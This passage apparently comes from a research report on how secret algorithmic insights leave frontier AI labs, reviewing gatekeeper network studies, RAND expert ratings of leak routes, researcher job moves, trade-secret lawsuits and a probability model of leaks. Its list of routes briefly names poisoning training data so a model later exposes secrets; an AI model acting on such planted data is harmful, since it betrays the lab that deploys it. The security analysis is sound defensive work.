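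Le Gallo and Plunket selected the first two groups for having many outside ties, so their 90 percent share is expected. Gatekeepers had only slightly more outside ties per person than external stars, and there were about half as many of them, so most outside ties belonged to people who were not central in their own region.

About a third of the inventors with above-average outside ties were gatekeepers, close to the 29 percent in Katz and Tushman's laboratory, even though the two studies used different kinds of contact, boundaries and cutoffs. The agreement makes it more likely that boundary spanners who are not gatekeepers usually hold most of the outside contacts.

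The gatekeepers' share depends on the definition, however. Le Gallo and Plunket also tried a broader one, similar to Breschi and Lenzi's, which counts anyone who provides a shortest path between a local inventor and an outsider. By that definition, 34 percent of the inventors were gatekeepers, and they held about 67 percent of the outside ties. Many of the external stars in the table also counted as gatekeepers.

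Gatekeepers may have so many outside ties because they invent more. They averaged 13.6 patents each, compared with 4.6 for all inventors, giving them about 42 percent of the total if each inventor on a shared patent gets full credit. Their 35 percent of outside ties is no more than expected from their share of the patenting. Patent records exaggerate the link between inventing and outside ties, because inventors can gain a tie only by sharing a patent. An inventor with many patents who never talks to outsiders socially may therefore appear better connected than a sociable engineer with one patent.

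### When the gatekeepers' share helps

Concentrating outside access in gatekeepers does not seem to help every city. In their chapter, Breschi and Lenzi counted how often a city's patents combined two areas of technology that were both new to the city. Cities where gatekeepers accounted for more of the external reach produced fewer of these combinations, about 6 percent fewer for an increase of one standard deviation in the gatekeepers' share. Direct connections may work better because each extra person in a chain can delay or distort the message. Gatekeepers may also withhold what they know.

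A companion article, *The role of external linkages and gatekeepers for the renewal and expansion* (Breschi and Lenzi, 2015), found that the relation depends on how specialized the city is. Its count of new combinations was slightly broader, including those in which only one of the two areas was new. Breschi and Lenzi estimated that if the share of reach passing through gatekeepers rose from 6 to 36 percent, new combinations would fall by 11 percent in a city whose technology resembled that of the cities it worked with, but rise by 5.8 percent in a city whose technology was quite different.

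This fits Katz and Tushman's theory that gatekeepers are most useful when people inside and outside use different technical languages. The sample is much larger than their 60 projects, but patents cannot show whether anyone translated between those languages. If the theory also holds for knowledge going out, outsiders would learn little from most staff at a laboratory with an unusual approach, and its gatekeepers would account for more of the risk.

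Le Gallo and Plunket measured the quality of individual patents by how often later patents cited them. Patents from teams with more gatekeepers were cited more often, while patents from teams with more external stars were cited less often. Patents were also cited more often when team members had previously worked with gatekeepers in their region, even if no gatekeeper was on the team. One would expect this if gatekeepers spread knowledge to people around them. But Le Gallo and Plunket describe their results as correlations, since good inventors may choose to work with each other.

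The published version, *Regional gatekeepers, inventor networks and inventive performance* (Le Gallo and Plunket, 2020), found that gatekeepers had a larger effect when their firms collaborated with other firms. Such collaboration gives staff legitimate reasons to talk to outsiders, and so more opportunities to disclose information they shouldn't.

### Knowledge that follows people to new jobs

Shared patents show who has worked together, but not whether anyone later used what they learned, so researchers often look at which earlier patents a new patent cites. Singh (2005), in *Collaborative Networks as Determinants of Knowledge Diffusion Patterns*, found that knowledge measured this way flows more strongly within regions and firms than between them, and examined whether ties between inventors could explain the pattern. Breschi and Lenzi cite it as evidence that knowledge flows weaken rapidly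 once inventors are more than about four steps apart.

People who live near each other may share knowledge because they are friends or because they read the same local news and attend the same events. Job changes help separate these explanations, since someone who moves away can keep the friendships but misses the events.

Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, estimated how much knowledge flowed back to places that inventors had left. If an inventor moves from Boston to Austin, for example, people in Boston may learn about the inventor's new work there. The flow to a previous location was about 50 percent greater than if the inventor had never lived there. Much of this came from relationships formed while working at the same institution. Companies' formal systems for sharing knowledge did not explain it.

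The effect was nearly twice as large between technical fields as within a field. People in the same field can probably learn about each other's work from journals and conferences, so an old friendship adds less. This suggests that former colleagues would matter less between laboratories that already follow each other's research closely. But a friend can still share unpublished information that journals and conferences can't provide, and patents don't contain that information either.

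Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, studied companies, which makes their evidence more relevant to leaks. They tracked 154 semiconductor firms and found 450 cases between 1980 and 1994 in which an inventor moved from one to another. After losing an inventor, a firm became more likely to cite the patents of the inventor's new employer. They controlled for other explanations, including alliances between the two firms, moves in the opposite direction, and how often the firm had cited the new employer before the move.

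Earlier research had shown that new employees bring knowledge from their old employer. News of the new employer's work may also reach their former colleagues, so a single job change can carry knowledge out of both companies.

Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest two reasons why knowledge flows back to the old employer. Former colleagues may stay in touch, and they quote a semiconductor executive who described "an industry where everybody knows everybody". Or the people left behind may start paying more attention to the new employer's published work, which would not be a leak. Citations can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. Even when former colleagues talk, they may not discuss anything new. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite an interview with an engineer who kept up with former collaborators mainly by giving them old information about his previous work.

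The effect was stronger when the two firms were far apart. Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest that neighboring firms have many other ways to learn about each other, such as professional associations and social gatherings. Moves were also more common between neighbors. In an average year, about 2.6 percent of pairings of firms in the same region had seen a move in the previous five years, compared with 0.6 percent of pairings across regions. If their explanation is right, preventing one move between two laboratories in the same city would do little to stop knowledge from passing between them.

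The dates of these moves are uncertain. Corredoira and Rosenkopf detected a move only when the same inventor appeared on patents from both firms, and the average gap between those patents was more than four years. They assumed that the inventor moved one year before applying for the first patent at the new firm. When they assumed a later date, the effect was smaller and less statistically significant, but in the same direction.

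### Do well-connected people carry more?

A departing gatekeeper probably takes more knowledge than a colleague who talks to few people, because the gatekeeper has heard about more projects. A gatekeeper also leaves behind more colleagues who might stay in touch. But none of these studies compares knowledge flows after gatekeepers move with those after other people move.

The closest evidence comes from Corredoira and Rosenkopf, who controlled for the number of patents departing inventors already had, to separate the effect of losing a very productive inventor from the effect of having a contact at the new firm. Patent counts do not measure how well connected the inventors were, because a productive specialist may know few colleagues and a gatekeeper may know a great deal about projects without sharing a patent on them.

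Gatekeepers might also matter more if they changed jobs more often. In genomics, they had patented for an average of 3.1 organizations, compared with 1.8 for all inventors, which Le Gallo and Plunket interpret as greater mobility. But gatekeepers also had about three times as many patents, and so more chances to appear with a new organization. Some of those organizations may have been partners on a joint patent rather than employers.

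In a small but more direct comparison, Katz and Tushman's follow-up found that supervisors who were gatekeepers left the laboratory at almost the same rate as other supervisors. If that is typical, gatekeepers would cause more than their share of the losses through job changes only if each one took more knowledge, or kept in closer touch with former colleagues, than others who left.

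## Expert judgement and case reports from AI labs

No published study appears to have mapped the gatekeepers inside a frontier AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models. Such a study would need the lab's internal messages or a survey of its staff, and some record of whom they talk to outside the lab. A lab could do its own study, but it would have good reason to keep the result secret, because spies and recruiters could use a list of gatekeepers to decide whom to approach. The available evidence comes from maps of other AI networks, experts' opinions, one researcher's account of what lab staff tell him, reports of job moves, and court cases.

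### The nearest things to a map

Recent studies of job moves in AI map companies instead of people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to build yearly networks of moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) connects two American firms if one has hired an AI worker from the other in the past five years. Neither study's networks show whether a person who left a lab knew about all of its projects or only one.

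Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, come closer, because their network includes individuals. It connects about 60 named people to about 40 organizations through jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the center, and they describe the network as small and dense. But they chose people in key leadership roles, so the network would look small even if thousands of less prominent researchers carried just as much knowledge between labs.

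Co-authorship provides some evidence that a few people can connect two groups of AI researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 conference papers and found that 5 percent of them accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. About 17 percent of collaborations crossed between the two fields. Removing the 200 best-connected of the 4,564 authors in the network reduced this to about 10 percent of the remaining collaborations.

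Safety and ethics researchers use different methods and terms, so Katz and Tushman's theory would predict that a few people make most of the connections between them. Researchers who train similar models at rival labs have much less to translate. Co-authorship data also record only work that people intended to publish, so they are a poor guide to how secret information spreads.

### How RAND's experts rated the routes

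Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, asked experts how algorithmic insights might escape. They held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which somebody could obtain an insight without authorization. They took 38 of these from an earlier RAND report on the theft of model weights and added six that matter more for insights:

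- watching or listening from outside the building
- recording devices inside it
- looking at somebody's screen
- former employees
- elicitation, which means steering an innocent-seeming conversation toward secret information
- tampering with training data so that a model later exposes information

The experts considered each route for five levels of adversary. The weakest was one person with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest was a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. According to the methods chapter, the experts said whether each route was feasible, and the researchers combined these yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The researchers scored defenses the same way and used the gaps between the two sets of scores to calibrate five levels of security.

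A high score of this kind means that many experts thought a route was feasible. It doesn't measure how easy they thought the route was or how often anyone uses it. Every expert could agree that a stranger might coax a secret out of a researcher at a conference, even if it had never happened.

The experts rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest adversary, including former employees, tricking current staff, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software from suppliers. All of these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. In discussion, the participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting information through people. It includes elicitation, former employees, bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. They also worried about employees accidentally revealing something in casual conversation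 or a conference talk.

The main reason for this priority is that insights can be very short. Participants said even some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. Former employees may not realize that something they remember is proprietary.

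These reasons are persuasive about what could happen, but the experts' backgrounds may have affected how they ranked it. The listed participants include three specialists in human intelligence but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so the panel probably knew more about how spies approach people than about what AI researchers tell their friends. Background clearly influenced some other judgements. People from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential. But the experts overwhelmingly agreed that human intelligence and insiders were primary risks.

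Documented cases are scarce. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no example of elicitation at an AI lab. Their example of a former employee is an engineer indicted in 2025 and accused of uploading technical files, so it does not show that people give away what they remember.

### Who would be the source

The experts rated routes, not people, so their scores do not show whether leaks would come mainly from a few employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the risk generally rises with the number of people who work with an insight. That would make an insight used by hundreds of engineers more vulnerable than one known to a small team, wherever the gatekeepers are.

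The human routes also involve different people. Boundary spanners should make a disproportionate share of accidental remarks because they talk to outsiders more often. In elicitation, the adversary chooses whom to talk to, and a sensible choice would be an internal communication star, who knows about many projects. This person may have had few outside contacts before the adversary, so a lab that measured everyone's usual outside contacts would not anticipate the choice.

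AI tools could make the source still harder to predict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest sensitive methods to people who are not allowed to see them. Because the assistant has broader access than any of its users, compartmentalization (giving each person only the sensitive knowledge their work needs) would then fail without anyone breaking a rule. Security staff at frontier AI companies told the researchers that this is a growing concern.

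The effect on gatekeepers could be considerable. In the laboratories that Allen and others studied, only people who talked to many colleagues had much to reveal about the laboratory as a whole. With an unrestricted assistant, an isolated boundary spanner could learn nearly as much by asking it questions. This depends on how a company sets up its tools. If the assistant can retrieve only what the user is already allowed to read, information stays compartmentalized, although permitted documents may still become much easier to find.

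### What a well-connected outsider hears

Experts can judge which routes are feasible without knowing how much information actually gets out. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris (2026) considers how much gets out from the perspective of someone who receives it. He is an AI safety researcher who works outside the frontier labs and often talks to people inside them.

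He compares how much he would learn from a job at a frontier lab, with the usual access, and from a crystal ball that reveals everything he would otherwise know some number of months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful to him if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead, and the median answer from lab staff he had asked was similar. He is not very sure of the figure and would like somebody to do a proper survey.

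In giving this figure, Shlegeris was valuing information by how much it would help him make AI safer, not estimating how long labs keep their technical secrets. For that purpose, he thinks the most important inside knowledge is how labs train models to behave well and how they respond to problems. He ranks algorithms and architecture last, though a competitor would probably rank them first. The figure also depends on how much he already hears from friends at the labs. Someone without such friends would gain more from a job there, and so would give a higher number.

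Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 2.5 months of algorithmic progress would cut the computing power a competitor needs by about 20 percent, and ten months would cut it by 58 percent. Shlegeris says that OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months.

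His account includes some direct evidence of leaks. Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others "occasionally spontaneously" tell him things that seem to be important proprietary information. These unprompted disclosures support the RAND panel's worry about casual conversation. He also hears a good deal about one lab from friends at another, so some news evidently reaches a competitor's staff before it reaches him.

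Shlegeris does not say how many people made these disclosures or how well connected they were. His acquaintances are also a biased sample, because they all talk to at least one outsider, Shlegeris himself.

Although labs compartmentalize some information, he also guesses that a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows. If so, ordinary technical staff have access to much of what is worth knowing, and a gatekeeper's wider contacts inside the lab would add less than they did in the companies that Katz and Tushman described.

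One commenter on the essay had the impression that much more information flows between labs than from labs to the public. They believed that labs had kept many trade secrets from open research, but could not easily reconcile this with Shlegeris's claim that openly released models are not far behind. Perhaps the secrets matter less than people think. Developers of open models may also have caught up partly through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

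Shlegeris himself thinks that little non-public information has been widely known across the frontier labs. The two views are compatible if a secret typically reaches one or two competitors but not all of them. His examples partly fit this. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the main result of Google DeepMind's "Chinchilla" research, on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published it, though they may have worked it out themselves rather than learned it through a leak. Shlegeris has also heard that when OpenAI was developing its reasoning models, it wrongly assumed that other labs already knew the method. In that case, a valuable idea stayed inside one company despite friendships between people at different labs.

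Hearing about a method is also less useful than having used it. Another commenter pointed out that people inside a lab can run their own experiments and question colleagues who have run others. An outsider who gets the same facts secondhand cannot do this, but a competitor can by hiring the person who ran the experiments.

### Researchers who change labs

Such hiring is now common. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical workers, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25 percent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one it lost, down from about twelve in 2023.

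An analysis by the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way (Fortune, 2025). For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one. If knowledge traveled only with the people who moved, Anthropic would have gained much more than it lost. However, Corredoira and Rosenkopf found that semiconductor firms also learned from the new employers of people who had left them, which is a reason to expect some knowledge to flow back to OpenAI and DeepMind.

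Some of the people who move between labs are prominent. In June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most current language models), was leaving DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, announced he was moving to Anthropic. Changing jobs is not evidence that someone disclosed secrets, and fame or a prize does not show how many colleagues consult them.

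News reports are more likely to cover a move when the researcher is famous, which makes movement look more concentrated than it is. Zeki's data avoid this problem but exclude managers and executives. Most of the gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory were project supervisors. If frontier labs are similar, and if Zeki counted team leaders as managers, the data would leave out many gatekeepers.

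People also leave in groups. Fletcher and Khan report that several of the people who refined OpenAI's GPT-4o model after its initial training left to start Thinking Machines Lab, and that three of them returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company, according to Zeki. When several members of a team move together, each can bring their own part of the work, so the new employer does not need one person who understands all of it. If the old employer had watched only its best-connected employee, it would have missed most of the loss.

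Outside recognition seems to make researchers more likely to change jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Because the two groups were similar, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation. But the research covers 2005 to 2020 and concerns recruitment by top firms in general, so it may not apply to moves between rival labs today.

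A lab that publishes less to protect its insights might therefore make its researchers less visible to competitors, but it might also give them a reason to leave. The founder of Zeki told Nolan that DeepMind's position worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, which included a six-month delay for some sensitive papers. Former staff complained that they had joined a research lab and then had to build products. Competitors were also offering large sums of money, so the timing is weak evidence that the publication rules drove anyone away.

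Workers' moves between employers are better documented than the knowledge they take with them. Li and colleagues found that in 2022 the top tenth of firms received 73 percent of the AI workers who changed employers, up from 56 percent in 2010. They counted only moves between firms with headquarters in the same region, and only firms that hired at least one such worker. When employees take knowledge to a new company, it is therefore likely to be one of a fairly small number of firms. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the frontier labs as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" that hires from the same small pool of researchers. This does not imply that a few people carry most of the knowledge, since a few labs could learn a great deal by hiring hundreds of researchers who each knew about one project.

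### Copied files and remembered knowledge

Courts are one of the few places where anyone examines in public what a departing employee took. In the clearest AI case, which concerned copied files, a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of Google's confidential information about AI technology (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge overturned the seven convictions for economic espionage because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*). The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

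Elon Musk's company xAI also alleges copying, in a suit it filed against one of its first engineers in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that he admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok models to OpenAI. The latest available account, a February 2026 article quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says he faces both the civil case and an FBI criminal investigation. No court is reported to have decided whether he took anything.

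xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. It accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI". She dismissed an amended version on June 15, this time without allowing xAI to revise it again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

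The ruling concerns what xAI had to allege to hold OpenAI responsible. It leaves open whether useful knowledge moved with the eight employees. This means employees could carry a good deal of remembered knowledge to a competitor without giving their former lab a case it could win.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over both files and what its former employees remember. Its claims were still allegations in the reports published that month. They concern hardware, but the alleged methods would work just as well for AI algorithms. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Apple, a former employee who had become an OpenAI executive interviewed current Apple staff for jobs, used Apple's project codenames to draw out information, and asked people to bring designs and prototypes. According to PPC Land, Apple also argues that hiring its former staff does not entitle OpenAI to use what they remember of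 Apple's confidential practices.

Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California. He thought OpenAI would have a problem if it was using confidential documents that employees had taken (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

If the allegations about interviews are true, the interviews involved the kind of elicitation that worried RAND's experts. Data on job moves would miss candidates who answer technical questions but are not hired, though they may have told a competitor as much as those who are.

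The prominence of copied files in these cases is weak evidence of how most knowledge leaves. Prosecutors and employers can prove copying more easily than conversation, because copying can leave a record on a company's computers and a conversation usually leaves none. Files also matter most for the more local insights, such as thousands of lines of code written for one company's hardware, which nobody could pass on in conversation.

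None of the reports describes how many colleagues or outsiders the accused usually talked to. Access to the files made copying possible, and an employee can have that access even if nobody consults them. The cases therefore do not support the idea that leaks come mainly from gatekeepers, but a handful of lawsuits could not rule it out.

### Outsiders with agreed disclosure rules

In late 2026, two labs also deliberately began giving outsiders regular access. In October, Anthropic (2026, *An update on independent evaluators*) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI (2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an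 agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators are appointed boundary spanners, but they have an easier task than the appointees in Nochur and Allen's study, who had to spread new technologies among their colleagues. An evaluator can do much of the job by publishing a report, which does not require a large network inside the lab. The arrangement also concentrates authorized disclosure in a few identifiable people, but this is not evidence that unauthorized disclosure is concentrated.

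Evaluators still remember information that is redacted from their published reports. METR works with both companies, so its staff could in principle learn things at one that would interest the other. But an evaluator does not build competing models, and it would lose its access and probably much of its reputation if it gave away a secret. A researcher who moves to a competitor has a stronger incentive to use what he or she knows, and no one reviews beforehand what the researcher tells colleagues.

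## A worked model of leakage and the effect of restricting contact

No published record appears to show who leaks research insights from AI labs. The case for gatekeepers as the main source is therefore an inference, and it depends on three claims:

- Gatekeepers have more outside contacts than their colleagues.
- They know more about the work going on inside the lab.
- In each contact with an outsider, they are at least as likely to give something away.

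There is good evidence that gatekeepers have more outside contacts than their colleagues, partly because researchers define gatekeepers that way. Among the future managers in the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied, gatekeepers had about three times as many outside conversations as the others.

The evidence for the claim about inside knowledge is less direct. It comes mainly from the Irish interviews, which suggest that people with many inside contacts know something about most projects.

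Nobody seems to have tested whether gatekeepers give away as much per contact as other staff do. They might give away more, because they are good at explaining things and need to offer outsiders something in return for information. But many are experienced supervisors, who probably know better than a new employee what the company wants to keep secret.

If AI research is a universal task, almost anyone who knows an insight can explain it to a peer elsewhere, so leaks would come from all over the lab. Leakage would depend mainly on how many people know the insight and how often they talk to outsiders. Katz and Tushman's finding that gatekeepers helped development projects but not research projects fits this view, although it concerns knowledge coming into the lab.

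### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose 600 people at a lab know an insight. Thirty are gatekeepers, each with a 5 percent chance of leaking it in a year, and the other 570 each have a 0.5 percent chance. With these invented numbers, we would expect an average of 1.5 leaks from gatekeepers and 2.85 from everyone else. Each gatekeeper is ten times as likely to leak the insight as another colleague, but gatekeepers account for only 34 percent of the expected leaks because there are so few of them.

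To find the chance of at least one leak, assume that leaks are independent, so that one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely. The chance that everyone keeps the secret is then the product of each person's chance of keeping it. With *m* gatekeepers who each leak with probability *g*, and *n* others who each leak with probability *r*, the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − g)ᵐ × (1 − r)ⁿ

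The chance of at least one leak among the 600 people is 1 − 0.95³⁰ × 0.995⁵⁷⁰, or about 99 percent. If none of the 30 gatekeepers leaked, the chance would still be 94 percent, since the other 570 people would produce an average of 2.85 leaks.

The table compares this with three other cases. Gatekeepers have a 5 percent chance of leaking in all of them.

| Who knows the insight | Yearly chance that each of the others leaks | Chance of at least one leak | Same chance if gatekeepers never leak | Gatekeepers' share of expected leaks |
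|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 gatekeepers, 570 others | 0.5% | 99% | 94% | 34% |
| 5 gatekeepers, 35 others | 0.5% | 35% | 16% | 59% |
| 2 gatekeepers, 38 others | 0.5% | 25% | 17% | 34% |
| 30 gatekeepers, 570 others | 0.05% | 84% | 25% | 84% |

Telling fewer people reduces the risk of a leak much more than silencing the gatekeepers in the original group. But if only 40 people know the insight and five of them are gatekeepers, ensuring that those five never leak it would cut the risk by more than half.

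The last row is the same as the first, except that everyone other than the gatekeepers is a tenth as likely to leak. This could happen if the insight were local and most of the staff could not explain it to an outsider. Silencing the gatekeepers would then reduce the chance of a leak from 84 to 25 percent. A lab deciding whether to concentrate on its gatekeepers therefore needs to know how often everyone else leaks, as well as how risky the gatekeepers are.

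Assuming that gatekeepers are ten times as risky probably overstates their share of the leaks. Their wider knowledge of the lab makes them more likely to know the insight, but everyone in the model already knows it, so this knowledge does not raise their risk of leaking it. If their extra risk came entirely from having about three times as many outside conversations, each gatekeeper would have a 1.6 percent chance of leaking, and together they would account for 14 percent of the expected leaks.

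### How realistic the rates are

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He calculated a yearly leak rate per person from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He deliberately overestimated how many people knew, so that his rates would be lower bounds. The rates ranged from about 4 in a million for the surveillance program to about 245 in a million for the FBI case.

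A secret known to 600 people would have a 14 percent chance of leaking in a year at the FBI rate, and about a 0.2 percent chance at the lowest rate. The average rate in the invented example is 0.7 percent per person, about 30 times the FBI rate, so the example's 99 percent chance of a leak is not an estimate for a real lab.

But whistleblowers are a poor guide to what engineers tell their friends. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if a member would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. Edward Snowden took a serious personal risk when he exposed the surveillance program. A researcher who mentions a training method at dinner probably takes a much smaller risk, and a researcher who brings the method to a new employer may benefit. AI insights could therefore leak at a far higher rate than Grimes's, and that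 rate could change sharply when somebody starts looking for another job.

His formula also gives different results for large risks. Grimes treats 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where *p* is the rate per person and *N* the number of people, as a yearly rate of exposure and calculates the chance of exposure from it. Because this rate can never exceed 1, the chance of exposure within a year can never exceed 63 percent, even if every member is certain to talk. The two methods give similar answers when the risk is small, but for the 600 people his would give 63 percent instead of 99.

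Both versions assume that leaks are independent of one another. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the same model, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that past events do not affect the chance of a leak now. Leaks from a lab probably come in clusters, for example when several members of a team leave together or a competitor starts a hiring drive. Suppose that nobody leaks in half of all years, and everyone is twice as likely to leak in the other half as in the original example. The average number of leaks would be the same, but the chance of at least one in any given year would fall from 99 percent to 50 percent.

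According to Shlegeris, OpenAI kept its o1 model secret for ten months, which is another reason to doubt that the invented rates apply to a large group. With 600 people and the original rates, a secret would last that long less than 3 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the group of 40 that includes five gatekeepers. Perhaps few people at OpenAI knew the important details, or perhaps researchers leak less than the model assumes.

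### Compact insights and know-how

In the model, a secret is lost after one disclosure. This assumption is reasonable for a compact insight, such as a new way to format prompts, which a researcher could explain in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast such insights with a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. They see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so a lab cannot assume that its most valuable insights are too long to repeat.

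Some people have kept compact ideas secret from the start. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had shown an early document about the "big blob of compute" to only a few people, and other documents to almost no one. He had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept early work on nuclear weapons secret. When so few people know a secret, the best-connected of them could easily account for most of the risk of a leak.

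An outsider will usually need to ask further questions after trying to reproduce a complicated method. Suppose that only one in twenty of the people who would let slip a compact insight would keep talking to the same outsider long enough to pass on this kind of know-how. For the group of 600, the chance of a leak would fall from 99 percent to about 20 percent.

The people most likely to leak would probably change too. An engineer with one close friend at a competitor has more opportunity to discuss the details than a gatekeeper with many acquaintances, and a competitor that hires the engineer can ask questions every day.

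The harm from a leak also depends on who receives it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is of little direct use without enough computing power, data and engineering talent, although someone without these could sell it to a better-equipped group. A conversation with a researcher at another frontier lab is therefore more dangerous than the same conversation with most other outsiders. Surveys that count every outside contact equally do not measure this difference.

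### Briefing people

The least disruptive policy is to tell people what is secret and how others might try to get it from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include security training for researchers in the second of their five security levels. According to Chief Executive's *Strategic Alliances*, some Western firms that feared exploitation by Japanese partners trained their scientists to protect information, while others avoided such partnerships.

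If a briefing halved each gatekeeper's chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak from the group of 600 would fall only from 99 to 97 percent. Briefing all 600 with the same effect would reduce it to 89 percent. In the group of 40, briefing the five gatekeepers would reduce the chance from 35 to 26 percent, and briefing everyone would reduce it to 19 percent. When few people know a secret, it is therefore sensible to brief the gatekeepers first, but there is little reason to brief only them, since a briefing takes little effort.

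None of these sources measures how much a briefing reduces leaks, and halving them may be optimistic. A briefing should work best on people who do not realize that something is proprietary, and less well on those who know and tell a friend anyway. The lab also has to say which ideas it considers secret, and a list of them would be valuable to a spy.

Gatekeepers might make a briefing more effective than calculated. If they already coach colleagues in dealing with outsiders, as Katz and Tushman thought, they could presumably also teach them what not to discuss.

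### Routing contact through a few channels

A stricter policy is to send outsiders' requests through a small office that decides what the company will tell them. This suits alliances between rivals, where each company wants to learn from the other without giving too much away. Hamel, Prahalad and Doz (1989) argued in *Collaborate with your competitors* that a company can work with its rivals and still come out ahead.

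If half of the leaks by ordinary staff in the model happened in official contact with partners, suppliers and customers, and a central office prevented all of these, the chance of a leak from the group of 600 would fall to 95 percent. This is about the same as if the gatekeepers never leaked. It assumes that the office itself leaks nothing, although its staff would be obvious targets for a spy. The office also could not control what researchers tell former colleagues and friends in their own time.

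If a lab routed outside contact through an office, it would probably lose some of the knowledge it now gets from outsiders. People who help only those they see as peers, like the tool workshop staff in the smaller Irish study, might be even less helpful to an office making requests on an engineer's behalf. The office also might not spread what it learned, since the appointed boundary spanners in Nochur and Allen's study passed little on to their colleagues.

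Alliances can also suffer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Defining the Social Network of a Strategic Alliance* blames many disappointing alliances on too little attention to personal relationships between the partners' boundary spanners. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes the underlying problem. A company that shares freely risks being exploited by its partner, but if both try to learn more than they share, they develop less knowledge together.

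Routing is therefore better suited to a supplier that needs a few specifications than to a joint research project. AI labs could use it for formal partnerships without extending it to every conference.

### Compartmentalization

Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who could leak a secret. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting algorithmic insights requires it. The framework strengthens compartmentalization at each successive security level, and each level keeps the measures from the levels below.

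Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at a frontier AI company. Another team has a secret method for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

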